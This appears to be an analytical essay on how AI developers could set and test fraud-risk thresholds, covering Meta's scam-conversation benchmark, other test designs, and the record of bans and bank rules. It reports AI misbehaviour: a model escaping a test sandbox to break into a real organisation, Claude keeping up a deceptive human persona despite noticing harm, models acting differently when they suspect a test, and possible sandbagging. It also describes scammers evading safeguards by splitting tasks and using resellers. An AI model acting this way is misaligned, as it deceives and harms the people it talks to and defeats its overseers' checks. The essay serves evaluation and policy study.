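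This benefit is far from certain. AI has so far made each worker more productive, which can increase a gang's demand for workers as easily as reduce it. A gang that no longer needed its captives might sell them or put them to other work rather than free them. There is also a moral objection to using their release to offset new victims' losses, since those victims gain nothing from it. The most defensible approach is to report the two effects separately, because there is no agreed way to convert between money, deaths and forced labour. The existing thresholds do not require one, since a risk can meet them through either deaths or financial losses.

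### Slow and spread-out harm

The last dispute is whether harm that builds up gradually can be catastrophic, however large the total. The Frontier Model Forum's criteria favour sudden or irreversible harm. It cites FEMA, the American emergency agency, which defines a catastrophic incident as one with "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" that severely affects things such as the economy, national morale or the working of government. A year of scams does not fit this description, because hospitals stay open and most people's lives go on as before.

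National risk registers make a similar distinction. Britain's register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response, and its catastrophic level applies to individual events. The government assesses chronic risks, which do their damage gradually, in a separate exercise. It separates the two because they need different kinds of response, and chronic risks are not necessarily smaller. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, yet governments deal with them through speed limits and vehicle standards rather than emergency plans.

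Slow harm leaves time to respond, and a response can work. Australia set up a national centre to bring together banks, police and technology companies, and Bagdoyan notes that the Australian government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported scam losses from 2022 to 2023. But governments may not use that time. Reported losses in the United States have risen every year since 2020, by nearly 430% in all, according to the FTC. Part of the reason may be that no single shocking event forces a government to act.

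The harm is also concentrated. In the FTC's data, 13% of the people who lost money account for 93% of the losses. If the world's $442 billion in losses were split equally among everyone, each person would lose about $55 a year, which nobody would call a catastrophe. For many of the people who lose the most, the loss is sudden and often permanent. Satyam and colleagues cite a Senate investigation which found that in 2023 three large American banks reimbursed customers only 12% of the time when scammers had tricked them into sending money over the payment network Zelle.

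Governments have begun to treat the combined losses from fraud as a security problem. The Wilson Center reports that delegates from more than 124 countries at the Global Fraud Summit in Vienna in March 2026 regarded fraud as a core global threat. Harm spread across many victims can deserve attention at the highest level, but that doesn't make fraud the kind of emergency that most safety frameworks were written for. The British arrangement suggests that a developer could assess fraud on its own scale, by the extra losses a model causes each year, and reserve "catastrophic" for harms that arrive too quickly to stop.

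## How a fraud threshold could be tested

Before release, a developer can't observe how much more money criminals would steal with a new model, so it has to estimate this from tests of what the model can do. Meta committed to such tests when it listed fraud in its framework.

### Meta's tests for Cyber 3

Meta sets numerical cutoffs for its two hacking outcomes. Testing starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If a model's success rate within ten tries is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as High until it has been tested on harder tasks. It stays at High if, for example, it takes over a realistic company network within ten tries without setting off standard alarms. It is acceptable for the simple challenges to overrate some models because the harder tasks correct those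 ratings.

Meta's framework does not yet set a numerical threshold for fraud (Cyber 3). Meta promises to work out which bottlenecks most limit scammers, decide which of them AI could remove, build a test for each, and set a score at which a model would count as High.

Meta first carried out part of this plan for Muse Spark, whose safety report it published in April 2026. It hired an outside firm, Charlemagne Labs, to analyse the costs and working methods of scams, and the firm identified tasks such as hacking and researching victims as the ones where AI could help most. Meta already had hacking tests, and it suggested that general tests of web search and computer use could stand in for a test of victim research. It added a test of conversation, which no existing test covered, but acknowledged that conversation was probably not the main bottleneck.

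The test has 852 scenarios, from romance scams to phishing aimed at experts. The model under test plays the scammer and tries to get a simulated victim to do something such as click a link or install software. A second model plays the victim and has secret instructions to be sceptical. A judge model then rates the scammer's messages for believability and consistency, and counts how many turns, out of at most five, the scammer remained plausible. The final score is the geometric mean of these three ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A model rated 80, 80 and 40 would get about 63:

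(80 × 80 × 40)^(1/3) ≈ 63

None of the three ratings measures whether the victim did what the scammer asked. Five turns is also very short for a crime that usually takes weeks.

Muse Spark scored 57.3, slightly above the best of four open-weight models. Meta concluded that such a small gain in persuasion would not let scammers expand enough to cause Cyber 3, and it rated the model's overall cyber risk as moderate. If conversation isn't what limits scammers, the conclusion is reasonable, but the test could hardly have produced any other result. Meta also does not say what score would have counted as High. None of the cyber evaluations in the April report measured automated laundering or account management, the two abilities that Meta's framework gives as examples for Cyber 3.

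Two later reports added little. In June, Meta tried the same scenarios on a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. The model refused all of them, so Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives no result for how well it could carry them out. Meta kept the cyber rating at moderate or lower, relying largely on its April tests of the original model.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives the next model a score of 5.1 on the same benchmark, less than a tenth of April's figure. The model had improved at most other tasks, so it is unlikely to have become that much worse at conversation. Meta doesn't explain the drop where it reports the score. In April it had warned that scores are comparable only if the maximum number of turns stays the same, so a change in that setting could be responsible. Refusals could also explain the drop, since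 the three commercial models in the comparison all ran behind their makers' safeguards and scored between 1.2 and 13.7, although Meta says it leaves refused scenarios out of the score and that its cyber ability tests focused on a version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training.

Meta could not rule out a High rating for the new model's cyber abilities before safeguards, mainly because the model had become much better at hacking. After adding safeguards, Meta rated the remaining cyber risk as moderate or lower but did not rate Cyber 3 separately. Meta has since published a further evaluation report, released with Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing From DeepSWE's* (2026).

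When Meta announced the new framework, it promised that its safety reports would explain "where our evaluations fell short". It has partly done this by acknowledging that conversation is not the main limit on scams. But the April and July reports still don't show whether Muse Spark became more or less useful to scammers in between.

### What other kinds of test can show

Developers and researchers have used several other designs, and each can answer a different question.

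| Design | Example | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion game | MakeMePay, Money Talks | Whether one model persuades better than another | Whether the model would run a real scam |
| Willingness test | Squire | Whether a model will run a scam when asked | What a model that refuses could do |
| Uplift study | Mai and colleagues | How much a model helps a human scammer | Schemes that need no human |
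| Trial with volunteers | Gressel and colleagues | Whether people trust and obey an agent | Strangers who never reply, and real losses |
| Sealed simulation | Meta's network-hacking tests | Whether a model can join the stages together | Whether real people and banks would react the same way |
| Monitoring after release | Meta's threat reports | What criminals do in practice | Anything before release |

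In OpenAI's MakeMePay, as Squire describes it, one model has instructions to act as a successful con artist and get another model to pay it during a conversation. The other model is told that it has just received a windfall of $100, which it should spend rationally. The test counts how often that model pays and how much. These two measures can rank con artists differently. A con artist that gets $5 in 90% of conversations averages $4.50 per conversation, while one that gets $50 in 30% of them averages $15. A developer whose threshold was based on losses would worry more about the con artist that averages $15, despite its lower success rate.

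Google DeepMind's Money Talks also measures persuasion through a task in which money is given away. Such tests are useful for comparing successive models if the target stays the same. They are weaker evidence about fraud, because giving up a windfall in a game is very different from sending savings to a stranger. A model can also be persuasive in a game but refuse to run a scam, or be willing to run one but bad at it.

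Squire's marketplace test measures willingness to defraud, scored by what happens to the buyer's money. It also has something close to a threshold, since it rates each model from 0 to 4 by how many of the four buyer types paid in advance at least 60% of the time. Kimi K3 was the only model to reach 4, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 got 0. With 30 conversations per buyer type, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so a model could easily land on the wrong side of the 60% line by chance. This is one of the easier problems to fix. About 370 conversations per type would reduce the margin to 5 points, and at Squire's average of 1.5 cents per conversation, they would cost less than $6 per type.

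The AI Security Institute's study by Mai and colleagues is closer to an uplift study, because the model assists a would-be scammer and doesn't talk to victims itself. Its scores indicate how much help a model offers. A more direct test of uplift would give two groups of people the same simulated victims to manage, let only one group use the model, and compare how many victims each person could handle in an hour. This would detect partial automation, which tests of full autonomy miss. It would also cost far more than a test between models, since people would have to spend days on it and the developer would have to repeat it for each major release.

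### The limit on deceiving real people

The most convincing test would be to let an agent contact strangers and see how much money it could get, but no ethics board would allow this. The trial by Gressel and colleagues, in which an agent asked volunteers to install a harmless app, is about as close as researchers can reasonably come. Even this involves some risk, because a week of friendship can matter to a lonely person. A careful researcher would screen out lonely people, but they are among the people real scammers look for, so the results might understate how well the agent would do against typical victims.

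Testers could make the request more realistic by giving volunteers $100 to keep and having the agent ask for it. They could return the money and explain the deception afterwards. But people may give up money they have just received more easily than their savings, a weakness this test would share with MakeMePay.

A trial with volunteers also can't show how many strangers would eventually pay. If one in 1,000 would, a tester would need to approach about 3,000 strangers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one payment, and doing that without their consent would be a scam operation.

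A test with no human participants can still harm people if it isn't properly isolated. In August 2026, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive about a cyber evaluation in which Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Meta was the third major developer to disclose that its agents had misbehaved in this way, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A scam agent that escaped from a test could message real people, and the developer might not be able to find them all afterwards. A fraud test therefore needs its own copies of messaging services and banks, with no connection to the real ones.

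### Testing stages or the whole scheme

For Cyber 3, Meta plans to test bottlenecks one at a time. This requires fewer resources than simulating a whole scheme, and it can identify a model that removes only one important obstacle. But success on separate stages does not reliably predict whether a model can combine them. If a model completed each of four stages 75% of the time, and failures at different stages were unrelated, it would complete the whole scheme only 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

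Meta's hacking results show a much larger gap. In April, Muse Spark solved 70% of a set of isolated attack tasks but none of ten scenarios that required it to move through several connected machines. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 82.5% of a similar set when given 20 attempts at each task. It completed one of the ten scenarios, in one of 20 attempts. A developer that saw only the isolated results might have concluded that the models could already run whole attacks.

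An equally large gap seems likely for fraud, though there is no direct evidence of one. An agent that builds trust must later remember what it told the victim, and it needs an account that still works when the victim pays. A developer could use separate tests as a sensitive first screen and run a full simulation only when a model does well on them, as Meta does for hacking.

Meta is unusually well placed to build part of such a simulation because it runs several platforms that scammers use. It could test whether an agent can create and keep accounts on a private copy of Facebook that runs the company's real detection systems. To simulate the laundering stage, it would need help from banks, which have good reason not to let an AI developer study how to get past their checks.

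Monitoring can show what real criminals do on real platforms, which simulations cannot, so a developer can use it to check whether its simulated scams resemble actual ones. Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers an animal-rehoming fraud that scammers had expanded using generative AI. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also covers fraud, scams and hostile uses of AI. Such reports are of limited use for setting a threshold on a new model, because the evidence arrives after release and a platform often can't tell which model wrote a message.

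### Refusals and models that suspect a test

A capability test should measure what a criminal could get from a model, including by removing its safeguards. Refusals hide what the model is able to do, as they did in Meta's June test. Leaving out the refused scenarios can skew the results, because the model may have attempted only the less harmful ones.

The next table shows how much this choice affects Meta's April results. The last column is a recalculation that gives each refused scenario a score of zero.

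| Model | Score without refused scenarios | Share of scenarios attempted | Approximate score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 57.3 | 68.8% | 39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.0 | 92.3% | 50 |
| GLM-5 | 52.5 | 57.6% | 30 |
| Qwen3 | 47.2 | 98.8% | 47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41.2 | 100% | 41 |

Muse Spark falls from first place to fourth. The first column is closer to ability and the last reflects both ability and willingness, so neither is simply right. The ranking is also uncertain because Muse Spark faced a newer version of the model that played victim and judge, and because a length limit cut off half of Kimi's replies.

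The remedy is to test a version of the model without refusal training. Meta's framework allows for this, and for extra training on the relevant tasks if the company plans to release the weights. Only the developer can easily make such a version of a closed model, so outside testers who use the public product will mostly measure its safeguards unless the developer gives them special access. With Meta's safeguards added, Muse Spark attempted less than 1% of the same scenarios.

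Models also sometimes suspect that they are being tested. Squire could read the seller's reasoning in 934 conversations and found signs of suspicion in 90 of them, including 38 with Opus and 32 with Kimi. In nine of the Opus conversations, the clue was a payment address ending in example.com, a domain reserved for examples. The models that suspected a test mostly did not go through with the scam, so Squire thinks suspicion may have made the models look slightly safer than they are.

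The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes continued because they treated the conversation as role-play, and they might have behaved differently if the buyer had seemed real. A tester could measure this effect by comparing the results of two versions of each scenario, one with an obvious clue that it isn't real and one with realistic details. Keeping some scenarios private would also help, because models may learn published ones during training. Squire published the full instructions so that others could repeat the experiment, but recommends private variants for future runs.

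A model might also hide its ability on purpose, which would be worse for a capability threshold. Meta's framework treats this as a danger in its own right and, under loss of control, lists tests that fail to predict real behaviour. In June, Meta looked for deliberate underperformance in dangerous subjects other than fraud and did not find enough evidence of it to act. The problem may grow as models become more aware of their own circumstances. Muse Spark scored 29.3 on a Google DeepMind test of this awareness, and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.1.

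### A worked example of a threshold

The following example combines a sealed simulation with a human comparison. **All its numbers are invented for illustration**, including the cost of the human-run scam. Charlemagne Labs analysed such costs for Meta, but Meta's account of the work gives no figures.

Suppose a tester builds a simulated world for romance-baiting, with 1,000 potential victims, a messaging service that closes suspicious accounts, and banks that freeze suspicious transfers. Most of the potential victims ignore messages from strangers. A team of people with ordinary software tries to run the scam first, and then each model tries it with its refusal training removed. The scam has four stages: first contact, building trust, persuading victims to pay, and moving the money.

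The human team spends 20,000 minutes on the 1,000 targets, or about 333 hours. At 10 cents a minute, the labour costs $2,000. Accounts and transfer fees cost another $400. The team obtains $20,000 from the simulated victims, so each dollar costs 12 cents to obtain:

($2,000 + $400) ÷ $20,000 = $0.12

A model crosses the threshold if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It completes all four stages without help once someone has set it up.
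- It needs no more than 200 human minutes per 1,000 targets, which is 1% of the human team's time.
- It spends no more than 6 cents per dollar obtained, half the human team's cost.

| Measure | Human team | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages completed without help | None | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Human minutes per 1,000 targets | 20,000 | 200 or fewer | 120 | 4,120 |
| Labour | $2,000 | | $12 | $412 |
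| Computing | $0 | | $288 | $288 |
| Accounts and fees | $400 | | $400 | $400 |
| Money obtained | $20,000 | | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per dollar obtained | 12 cents | 6 cents or less | 5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Result | | | **Crosses** | **Stays below** |

Model A crosses the threshold even though it obtains less money than the human team. It persuades fewer victims, but it takes a person only two hours to set up, so a gang could make up the difference by using it to approach more people.

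Model B handles the first two stages alone. Persuading the victims to pay and moving the money still takes people 4,000 minutes, on top of the two hours of setup. The model meets the cost condition but fails the other two. However, it would let the same staff handle nearly five times as many targets (20,000 ÷ 4,120 ≈ 4.9), and it might count as dangerous under Meta's framework, which covers the automation of a single stage. A developer that considered Model B dangerous could drop the first condition and raise the limit on human time to 5,000 minutes. Model B would then cross the threshold, but many existing models might too, because conversation is the part of a scam they already do best.

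The result also depends on which criminals the human team represents. If the team were a gang whose captive workers cost 2.5 cents a minute, the human-run scam would cost only 4.5 cents per dollar obtained, and the limit would fall to 2.25 cents. Model A would still cost about 4.9 cents, so it would no longer cross the threshold. If the main worry is that AI will bring more people into the crime, it makes sense to compare against newcomers, who would have to pay ordinary wages.

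### Where false alarms would come from

Simulated victims may be easier to fool than real people. Having the human team face the same victims removes part of this error because gullible victims make both sides look more successful. The remaining error depends on whether simulated victims respond differently from real people to text written by a model. If they found it more convincing, every model would look too dangerous. A small trial with volunteers could check this by comparing how people and simulated victims respond to the same messages.

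Unrealistic simulated banks would be a more serious problem. Suppose that real banks would stop 80% of the payments Model A obtained in the simulation, but only 20% of those obtained by experienced human launderers. Model A would keep $2,800 and spend 25 cents per dollar kept, while the human team would keep $16,000 and spend 15 cents. Model A would be a worse investment than the human team, even though it would have counted as a threat in the simulation.

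The number of attempts also affects the result. A model that completed the whole scheme only 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Counting a single success makes sense for hacking, where one break-in can do enormous damage. But a scam makes money from many victims, so the average result over all runs is a better guide to the harm. The third condition in the example already allows for this, as long as the tester includes the cost of failed runs.

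A simulation with 1,000 targets can also miss obstacles that appear only at a larger scale. Banks and platforms might overlook a few dozen suspicious accounts but notice 50,000 that behave alike. A model that crosses the threshold in the test could therefore be unable to cause losses anywhere near a severity bar. Running the simulation at several sizes would show whether the cost per dollar rises with scale, but only if the simulated banks and platforms could recognise such patterns.

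A false alarm would be hard to identify even after release. If a model crossed the threshold but few criminals then used it for scams, the test might have been wrong, or the safeguards the developer added in response might have worked. An open-weight model with similar scores would be a better check, since criminals could remove its safeguards. If they had the model for a year and still relied on people to persuade victims and move the money, the developer would have good reason to doubt its simulation.

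## Whether crossing the threshold would reduce fraud

Crossing a fraud threshold would rarely stop a developer from releasing a model. It would usually require the developer to add safeguards, most of which developers already apply under their usage policies. Even if the test is accurate, the threshold's value therefore depends largely on how well those safeguards work against scams.

### Scams that look like ordinary business

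In September 2026, Anthropic described a dating-app network that had got past most of these defences. A studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep talking once their quota ran out. The personas ran without supervision, but the studio hired real people, about one for every three personas, for video calls and social media follows.

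This is closer to an end-to-end scam than anything insiders have reported from the scam compounds, although users were buying messages rather than handing over their savings. The studio took payment through in-app purchases and outside payment processors, so it may not have needed the mule accounts that limit other scams.

Refusal training failed because the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app. The false advertising and the billing happened elsewhere and were not visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively every conversation that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the persona, including in some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

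A developer could train its models never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Honest companion services would lose little, since their customers already know they are talking to an AI. But this training would protect only people who think to ask, and the studio's software tracked which users were becoming suspicious, so it could have passed them to a human worker.

Criminals can also divide a scheme into tasks that look harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the hacker split the work across smaller sessions. Scams are even easier to divide than hacking, because writing a dating profile, translating a greeting and designing a payment page are all ordinary requests.

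Monitoring a whole account can reveal patterns that single messages don't, but scammers are rare among a developer's customers. Suppose that 100 out of a million accounts belong to scammers, and that a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It would flag about 10,000 honest accounts, so more than 99% of the accounts it flagged would be honest. For 95% of the flagged accounts to belong to scammers, the detector could wrongly flag only about five honest ones. Sales agents, companion apps and customer-service bots would be among the honest accounts most likely to be flagged, since they also hold friendly, scripted conversations with many strangers at once.

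Some gangs make monitoring easier by doing their office work with the same model they use for the scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a scam probably run from Cambodia that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take in the final demand. A few users told ChatGPT their occupation was "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A more careful gang could do this work on another model. The dating-app studio used several AI providers for different jobs, so no single provider handled the whole operation.

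Identity checks could make it harder for banned customers to return. Anthropic may now ask Claude users for identification, which an outside company, Persona, collects and stores, according to Business Today (2026). But the dating-app studio bought its access through resellers, who can give a customer a new account whenever Anthropic bans the old one. Anthropic reports that such services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Identity checks also don't reveal what a customer intends, and an app studio may be a genuine registered company that could pass them.

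In biology, Anthropic has concluded that filters can't reliably identify a user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Copying this for fraud would mean restricting ordinary conversation, which is hardly practical. A narrower version might work if it required approval only for customers who deploy human-like personas to large numbers of the public.

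Limits on bulk messaging have a similar problem. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for the dating apps in two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day, but only 36 a day for each persona. If the studio had spread the traffic over 1,000 accounts, each would have sent about 169 messages a day, no more than a small shop's customer-service bot might send. A limit therefore works only if new accounts are hard to get, which again depends on identity checks.

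### What enforcement has achieved

Developers have banned many scammers under their usage policies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network near the Cambodian town of Poipet that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that its own monitoring had not already caught the network. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports earlier bans on networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

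Platforms act on a much larger scale. Meta (2026) removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers a joint operation in May 2026 with the US Justice Department, Thai police and other companies. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for account bans of every kind.

| Company and period | Action | What is known about the harm |
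|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported February 2026 | Banned the "Date Bait" accounts | Probably hundreds of victims a month; scammers' messages suggested takings of thousands of dollars a day |
| OpenAI, reported July 2026 | Banned the Poipet network | Possibly hundreds of targets; total losses unknown |
| Anthropic, reported September 2026 | Banned the dating-app studio | At least 25,000 people contacted; no figure for losses |
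| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons | No separate figure for fraud |
| Meta, 2025 | Removed 159 million scam ads and 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres | No figure for losses prevented |
| Meta and partners, May 2026 | Removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups; contributed to 63 arrests | Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, froze more than $3 million |

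None of these figures measures how much money victims kept because of a ban. OpenAI's estimates come mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and the company couldn't verify them. The $3 million that Coinbase froze comes closest, but the criminals had already taken that money from victims.

The number of bans is a poor measure of success. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and almost eight times as many in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect better detection, more abuse or resellers opening more throwaway accounts. Customers appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, less than 0.4% of all bans. That low figure doesn't show that the bans were accurate, because some honest customers may have gone elsewhere instead of appealing.

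A ban also prevents little fraud if the gang recovers quickly. If a gang stealing $5,000 a day needed a week to move to another model, and could steal nothing in the meantime, the ban would prevent $35,000 in losses. It might prevent less if the gang went back to writing its own messages.

Meta's detection systems helped cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by more than 80%, a result that is closer to a measure of harm. But scammers then began posing as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder to check. Meta acknowledges that disruption usually displaces scammers rather than eliminating them. It also found that behaviour, such as many accounts sharing a few devices, often exposed networks whose posts looked innocent. An AI developer has less of this evidence when a scammer relays all the victims' messages through their own server.

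Stricter safeguards could also block people who use AI to protect themselves, for example if a model refused to discuss suspicious messages. In 2025, OpenAI said people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That ratio doesn't show whether ChatGPT reduces fraud, because one scammer may reach hundreds of people.

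### Whether scammers would switch models

Restricting one model prevents little fraud if scammers can do the same work with another. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an OpenAI report, found that the people OpenAI banned increasingly used several models and mostly added AI to methods they already had. In a political case from 2026, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

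Anthropic found researchers building a service that sent more permissive models the biology questions Claude would normally reject. A scam gang could similarly switch to an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer can monitor its conversations or close its account. In Meta's April test of scam conversations, the best open-weight model scored only about three points below Muse Spark, so the gang might not lose much capability by switching.

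Restrictions on the newest model would also leave older ones available. The scams in Anthropic's September report all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. A fraud threshold that applied only to new releases would not have affected the dating apps.

The best reply is that models still differ, and small differences compound over the stages of a long scheme. In the earlier four-stage example, a model with a 75% success rate at each stage completed the whole scheme 32% of the time. At 65% per stage, the figure falls to 18%, so a gang that had to use the slightly weaker model would complete little more than half as many schemes. This calculation is for fully automated schemes, and the difference matters less if people handle the difficult stages.

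Criminals' choices suggest that they care which model they use. The dating-app studio used a small model from another company to suggest short replies for its human workers, but went through resellers to keep using Claude for the full conversations. It may have valued Claude's quality, or the resellers may have been cheap. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT even though China has capable open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't know why.

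Anthropic has some direct evidence from biology that pushing people towards weaker models limits the harm. Its filters forced a researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses to use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave mostly clerical help. But weaker models are already good at much of the work of fraud, and may be able to flirt convincingly in a romance scam even if they can't design an experiment.

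The conversations cost so little that expense is unlikely to stop anyone who steals thousands of dollars per victim. Convenience may matter more, because running a large open-weight model takes hardware and some technical skill, or at least a hosting company that does little to vet its customers. An established gang can arrange this more easily than a newcomer, so safeguards on hosted models may do more to keep new people out of fraud than to reduce what existing gangs earn.

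The argument for restrictions is much stronger for the first model that can run a whole scheme, because scammers would have nothing equivalent to switch to. Suppose such a model would cause $15 billion of extra fraud a year, safeguards would prevent half of it, and an unrestricted rival would appear after six months. The safeguards would prevent $3.75 billion of fraud:

$15 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 years = $3.75 billion

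All three inputs are invented, but they show that the benefit depends on how long the lead lasts. If the rival appeared after one month, the safeguards would prevent only $625 million. A developer about to publish a model's weights can make the most difference, because its own release could end the delay.

### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, Britain has instead required payment firms to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment scams, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. Satyam and colleagues note that these payments are hard for banks to detect because the customer, the device and the password are all genuine. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half.

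Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that losses to these scams over Britain's main instant payment system were about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, so the net benefit was £17 million to £29 million a year.

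The rule applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud, which had the most to lose, cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Unusually high rates often fall somewhat without any policy, but the firms also told the evaluators that the rule had led them to strengthen their controls.

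Some scammers probably changed how they took payment. Losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. If scammers switching to international payments caused the whole £39 million rise, the true reduction in fraud would be £34 million, less than the added costs. Frontier Economics could not determine how much of the rise came from this switch. But fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the comparison with 2023 understates the benefit.

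The result is also least informative about romance-baiting. To compare the two periods fairly, the evaluators counted only scams that victims reported within six months, but investment scams may take 18 months on average to report.

Refunds help victims even when prevention fails. In the first 18 months, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in scams eligible for refunds, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, although critics had feared that people would become careless if they expected a refund. That figure may understate carelessness, because firms told the evaluators that they found it hard to reject claims on that ground.

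The British effect is modest, but bank rules work whichever AI model a scammer uses, and even if the scammer uses none. On the earlier estimate, one model might account for $5.7 billion of the world's $442 billion in fraud losses, or about 1.3%. Bank rules that cut worldwide losses by that share would prevent as much fraud as removing the model's entire contribution. A future model that could run whole schemes might contribute far more, and bank rules would then have more fraud to stop.

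### Platforms and the industry accord

Social media companies have weaker incentives to stop fraud than British banks because they can earn money from scammers' advertising. Reuters reported from internal documents that Meta projected 10% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged other suspected scammers higher prices. Meta called the revenue estimate rough and too broad, and said the higher prices were meant to reduce scam advertising.

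The documents also describe a special team that cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue in 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. The banned ads included gambling and pornography as well as scams, and Meta said the team was always temporary. Still, the reversal suggests that Meta could have blocked many more banned ads than it did.

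Fines may not deter platforms from running scam ads. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. It now plans to get 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%. Verification could stop scammers before they start a conversation with a victim, whichever AI model they use. The "Date Bait" scam found its victims through paid social media ads, which OpenAI thinks contributed more to the scam's reach than AI-written text did.

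The *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026), the voluntary agreement from the Vienna summit, is much weaker than the British rule. Signatories promise to prohibit scams in their usage policies, enforce those policies promptly, verify users in proportion to the risk and share information. The accord sets no targets, deadlines or penalties. The list of signatories in *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) does not include Anthropic or any bank.

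The accord also proposes tougher checks on payments than on messaging. There is a good case for this, since Meta found that moving money remains one of the main obstacles to automating fraud, and extra checks on every message would burden billions of legitimate conversations. But the proposal would leave much of the work to banks, while messaging companies ask governments to protect them from liability when they act against scams in good faith.

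Britain's Payment Systems Regulator wants technology and telecoms companies to do much more. By the end of 2026, it plans to publish data on which platforms scammers use to find their victims, which would let outsiders compare the signatories' promises with their results.
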